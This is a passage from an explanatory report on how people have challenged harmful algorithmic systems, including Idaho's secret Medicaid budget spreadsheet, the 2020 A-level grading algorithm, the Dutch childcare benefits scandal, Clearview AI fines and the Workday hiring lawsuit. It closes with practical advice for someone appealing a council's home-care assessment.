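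From 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply. The complaint quoted by Courthouse News describes unexplained cuts of up to 42%. Their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told the US Senate about a man whose budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). When Eppink, who then worked for Idaho Legal Aid, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the budgets, the state's lawyers replied that this was a "trade secret".

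He helped thirteen people sue in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. They could not yet prove that the formula was wrong, because they had not seen it, but they could argue that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to proper notice and a fair hearing before the government takes something away. The secrecy supported this argument, because they could not challenge a calculation they were not allowed to see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Temporary Restraining Order* (2012) restored their services within weeks, on 3 February 2012. An injunction reproduced by Justia then required the state to give unredacted copies of its budget spreadsheets to any participant who asked.

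The trade secret was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. Eppink's team questioned several officials under oath, and each said a colleague could explain the cuts. None of them could, so the plaintiffs hired three experts.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state began with 3,512 records, but many contained errors or gaps, such as a budget of $24 million for one person, and its software could use only 733. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked how many people this affected. In an earlier period, when staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they looked at. That figure is high, but it overstates the tool's general error rate, because the people who asked were probably those with the worst budgets.

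The judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. He was just as critical of the appeals process. A budget could rise only if "health and safety" required it, but no rule defined the phrase. Hearing officers had no authority to change a budget, and they refused to let people use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help them appeal. The judge ordered the state to provide written standards, reasons for refusals and access to the relevant pages of the booklet. Before confirming a cut, the state also had to find a competent person who had agreed to help with the appeal.

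This was about as complete a victory as challengers can hope for, and the state agreed to replace the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) describes what happened next. The judge approved the settlement in January 2017, with a goal of finishing in two years. The state chose a new assessment with the help of a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers, but no one asked whether participants could see its manual. The publisher refused to let them, although, according to Eppink, it sold the manual on its website for $130. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that the state must disclose the manual in budget appeals or find another supplier, as Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

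By then the state had also missed a June 2022 court deadline. In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out a settlement. In March 2025 the original judge found the state in contempt of court for the delay and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He called the decision close because the state had made serious efforts and could not have foreseen some of its problems. In January 2026 the state was back at "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

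Pi and colleagues classify the Idaho tool as abandoned, but the 2025 order describes it as still in use. The settlement's temporary protections have helped participants more than the promised replacement has. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that, until a new system is ready, participants' budgets will stay at their highest level since July 2011. This benefits people who were in the programme before the cuts, but newer participants may never have had a higher budget.

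### A-level grades and Dutch childcare benefits

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places in England, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, graded students with an algorithm that combined teachers' rankings of their students with each school's past results. When the results came out on 13 August, many grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and state schools suffered most. Students protested and threatened legal action. On 17 August the government decided to use the teachers' grades instead, and a parliamentary inquiry followed.

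The students had two advantages over the people in Idaho. They all got their results on the same morning, so they could compare them and see a pattern by lunchtime. The government also had the teachers' grades already, so it could replace the algorithm without building anything. The teachers' grades were higher overall, so universities had to find room for more students, but this was much easier than designing a new way to assess thousands of disabled people.

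Pi and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority's algorithm treated foreign and dual nationality as signs of a higher risk of fraud in childcare benefit claims. Between 2013 and 2019, the authority wrongly ordered parents to repay money. The pattern stayed hidden for years. Each family received its own demand, and nothing in it would have shown that their nationality had counted against them.

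An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and in January 2021 the government resigned. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The state abandoned the algorithm and began compensating the families, which has taken years. Someone had to compare many cases to show what these families had in common, as with the tutors whom iTutorGroup's software rejected for their age.

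### Enforcement against Clearview AI and Anthropic

Proving a violation is of limited use if nobody can make the organisation comply. Clearview AI built its facial recognition service from photographs it collected online without people's consent. From 2022 to 2024, French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators fined it a total of €95.7 million. Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying, arguing that it is an American company with no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's executives, who may be easier to hold to account than the company if they travel to Europe.

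In June 2025, in a lawsuit brought by authors, a US judge held that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but that its use of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors kept the right to sue over what its models produce. Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial, because US copyright law lets courts award $750 to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, which for 500,000 books is between $375 million and $75 billion.

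Pi and colleagues attribute the different results to enforcement. That probably explains part of the difference, but the cases also differ in other ways. One was about copyright and the other about privacy, and Anthropic had far more money and was negotiating a settlement rather than being fined.

A better comparison is between Clearview's conduct in different places. In Illinois, a court rejected its argument that the state's biometric privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. It withdrew from Canada, where it had a contract with the national police, in July 2020 during an investigation by privacy regulators. The company and the basic complaint were the same, but American courts could reach its assets and it had a customer to lose in Canada. This supports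 the view that enforcement matters, though the laws in the three places also differ.

### Workday and the gap between vendor and client

Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. Workday replied that it only provided software and that its customers decided whom to hire. An employer could similarly say that it had relied on Workday. Suing employers one by one would also have been hard, because Mobley would have had to find out how each had used the software.

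In July 2024 a federal court in California rejected a job applicant's claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was an "agent" of the employers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court found it plausible that customers had delegated their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. This closes part of the gap in responsibility between vendor and client. But the decision depended heavily on how much the software decided on its own, so vendors have a reason to call its outputs suggestions. In a lawsuit over denied medical care, the insurer UnitedHealth already describes its algorithm as only advisory.

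In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that there may be millions of them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) note that the court allowed this even though the applicants wanted different jobs at different companies, which may have used the software differently. The ruling is provisional, and Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different.

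The case also shows how quickly people challenging AI systems can lose an ally. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a particular group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that guidance the agency had cited was later deleted. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, has since backed Mobley, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

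According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that this part of age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Nearly three years after Mobley sued, the two sides were still arguing about which laws applied, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

### Lawyers, experts and people to sue with

The man in Idaho who lost $18,000 a year could not sensibly have sued by himself. Eppink's team spent more than $40,000 on a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disabilities, and its lawyers and paralegals worked more than 2,000 hours. The experts cost about $3,100 for each of the thirteen plaintiffs. In 2016 the judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees. Awards like this make it possible for lawyers to take cases for clients who have no money, but Eppink's team had to work for four years first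 and would have got nothing if it had lost.

Legal aid had a similar effect in Arkansas. In 2016 the state introduced an algorithm that cut many disabled people's hours of home care, and legal aid groups helped them sue. The evidence they obtained showed that the algorithm ignored some medical conditions. Courts ruled against the state, which replaced the algorithm in 2019. In a 2023 settlement, the state agreed to pay damages and to explain future cuts in detail. These two cases don't show how often legal aid succeeds, but people who depend on the state for help with washing and eating probably could not have sued without it.

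They also needed help with ordinary appeals. A service coordinator in Idaho told the court that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that hearings alone usually took two to four hours. The state now says it will train and pay coordinators to represent people. This is a good model for the home-care council, since the daughter has little time to learn its rules. Comparing the results of appeals with and without a representative would make its value clearer.

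A representative action lets a few people sue for a whole group. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) extended the protections to every participant, though only 10 to 15% of those who received a budget appealed it. The state objected that some people's budgets had not fallen and others were satisfied with theirs. The judge replied that every participant had an interest in proper notice and a fair hearing. Challenging the procedure therefore suited a group better than arguing separately over thousands of budgets.

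Unions can do this for their members, and they already exist when a dispute begins. Houston's teachers' federation sued in 2014 over a secret algorithm that scored teachers' performance. A 2017 settlement bars the school district from dismissing teachers based on scores they have no way to challenge. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023. Public-interest groups can help people who have no union, but they can take only a few of many cases and may not take one from a small group of home-care residents.

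### Registers, shared records and monitoring

Idaho had used automated budgets for several years without telling recipients. Eppink calls it a lucky coincidence that his clients found him when he had time and that he was naive enough to ask how the state had calculated their budgets. A public register of AI systems would make such discoveries depend less on luck. The Netherlands has had a national register of government algorithms since 2022. A charity could use one to find which councils score residents, then ask about the form. But an entry is useful only if it is accurate and someone reads it, and there is little evidence that registers have helped people win challenges.

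Publishing the system itself before use has a better record. Missouri released a new algorithm for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid care and invited comments. Legal aid groups and an audit found errors, and the state delayed using the algorithm until October 2024. Pi and colleagues report that fewer people lost care than early projections suggested. The projections may have overestimated the losses, but the state did hear about the errors before anybody lost care because of them.

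Shared incident records could help people discover that others have had similar problems. The AI Incident Database helped Pi and colleagues find cases, but they do not measure whether it helps people who challenge AI systems. They describe a more direct kind of sharing in Peculiar, Missouri, where residents opposed a $1.5 billion data centre. A woman in Indiana who had helped stop a similar project gave them her campaign materials. In October 2024 the town removed data centres from its permitted land uses. Home-care residents in different towns could share appeal letters and expert reports in the same way, as long as they removed private medical details.

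After a successful challenge, someone has to make sure the result lasts. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the police got around the ban by having others run searches for them, and that year voters also weakened the rules on approving surveillance tools. Idaho has stronger monitoring arrangements. The judge kept the power to enforce the settlement, and the special master has to consult people who use the services, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). These arrangements have not led to a new tool, but without them the state could have missed its deadlines without consequences.

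Monitoring also matters because organisations may settle with the person who complains and leave the system unchanged. Abiri recommends that remedies correct both the outcome and the rule that produced it.

### When challenges do harm, and when cooperation works better

Adversarial challenges are often slow. Of the 43 cases, 13 ended in the year they began, but 17 were still open when Pi and colleagues finished their study. A quick end doesn't always mean success. The 13 include a hunger strike against Anthropic and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which count as ended because neither achieved its demand.

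Lawsuits can delay improvements. An Idaho official testified that the state had planned to test its budget tool regularly but stopped on legal advice because of the litigation. The long dispute also affected care providers, who had changed their businesses to fit a new system that never arrived. In January 2026, the state listed the money set aside for that system's services as a possible budget cut. Supporters of the lawsuit can fairly reply that the state had not tested the tool properly before anyone sued. A court could reduce these delays by ordering tests during a case and limiting how the other side may use the results.

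Challenges also favour people who are already organised. Medical residents at Stanford and A-level students could protest together and attract reporters, while people with severe disabilities living alone in rural Idaho could not. This is a strong reason to fund legal aid and representative actions. It is a weak reason to discourage challenges, because the Idaho lawsuit also protected people who had never complained. Without the lawsuit, only people able to handle an appeal would have had any chance.

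The most difficult objection is that a successful challenge may end a useful system, because public pressure can reflect how unpopular a system is rather than whether it does more good than harm. Health New Zealand used a score that gave some weight to ethnicity when setting priorities for surgery, in order to reduce existing inequalities. Critics called it discriminatory, and the agency dropped it in 2024 even though a review had found it ethically justifiable. Apple cancelled a plan to scan users' photographs for images of child abuse after objections about privacy, which may have protected many people's privacy but left some children less safe.

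The publisher of Idaho's second assessment withdrew it because of the fight over the manual. This was less clearly a loss of this kind, because Eppink reports that preliminary figures suggested the assessment would not meet the needs of 23% of people in one group at all, and would only "somewhat" meet those of another 23%. Stopping a system is easier to defend when the alternative is tolerable and the organisation has refused to let anyone test the system.

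Cooperation is likely to work better before an organisation has bought or introduced a system, when it has no past decisions to defend. It also suits problems where both sides want the same thing. After ruling against Idaho's tool, the judge told the two sides to improve it together, because both wanted accurate budgets and he expected them to reach a better result than he could impose. Years later he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of a state agency.

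But Idaho also shows the limits of cooperation. The state refused to explain its formula until a court ordered it to, and only the lawsuit got the plaintiffs' lawyers a seat on the working group that later chose a new assessment. Even then, the group missed the problem with the manual. Cooperation works best when participants can get the information they need and can turn to someone else if the organisation stops listening.

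For the daughter, this means a meeting with the council is worth trying first, especially if the council has not yet renewed its contract for the tool. She should ask for the scoring rules in writing and find out the deadline for an appeal before she agrees to any meetings. In Idaho, people had 28 days to appeal against a decision on their services, and a friendly discussion could easily last longer.
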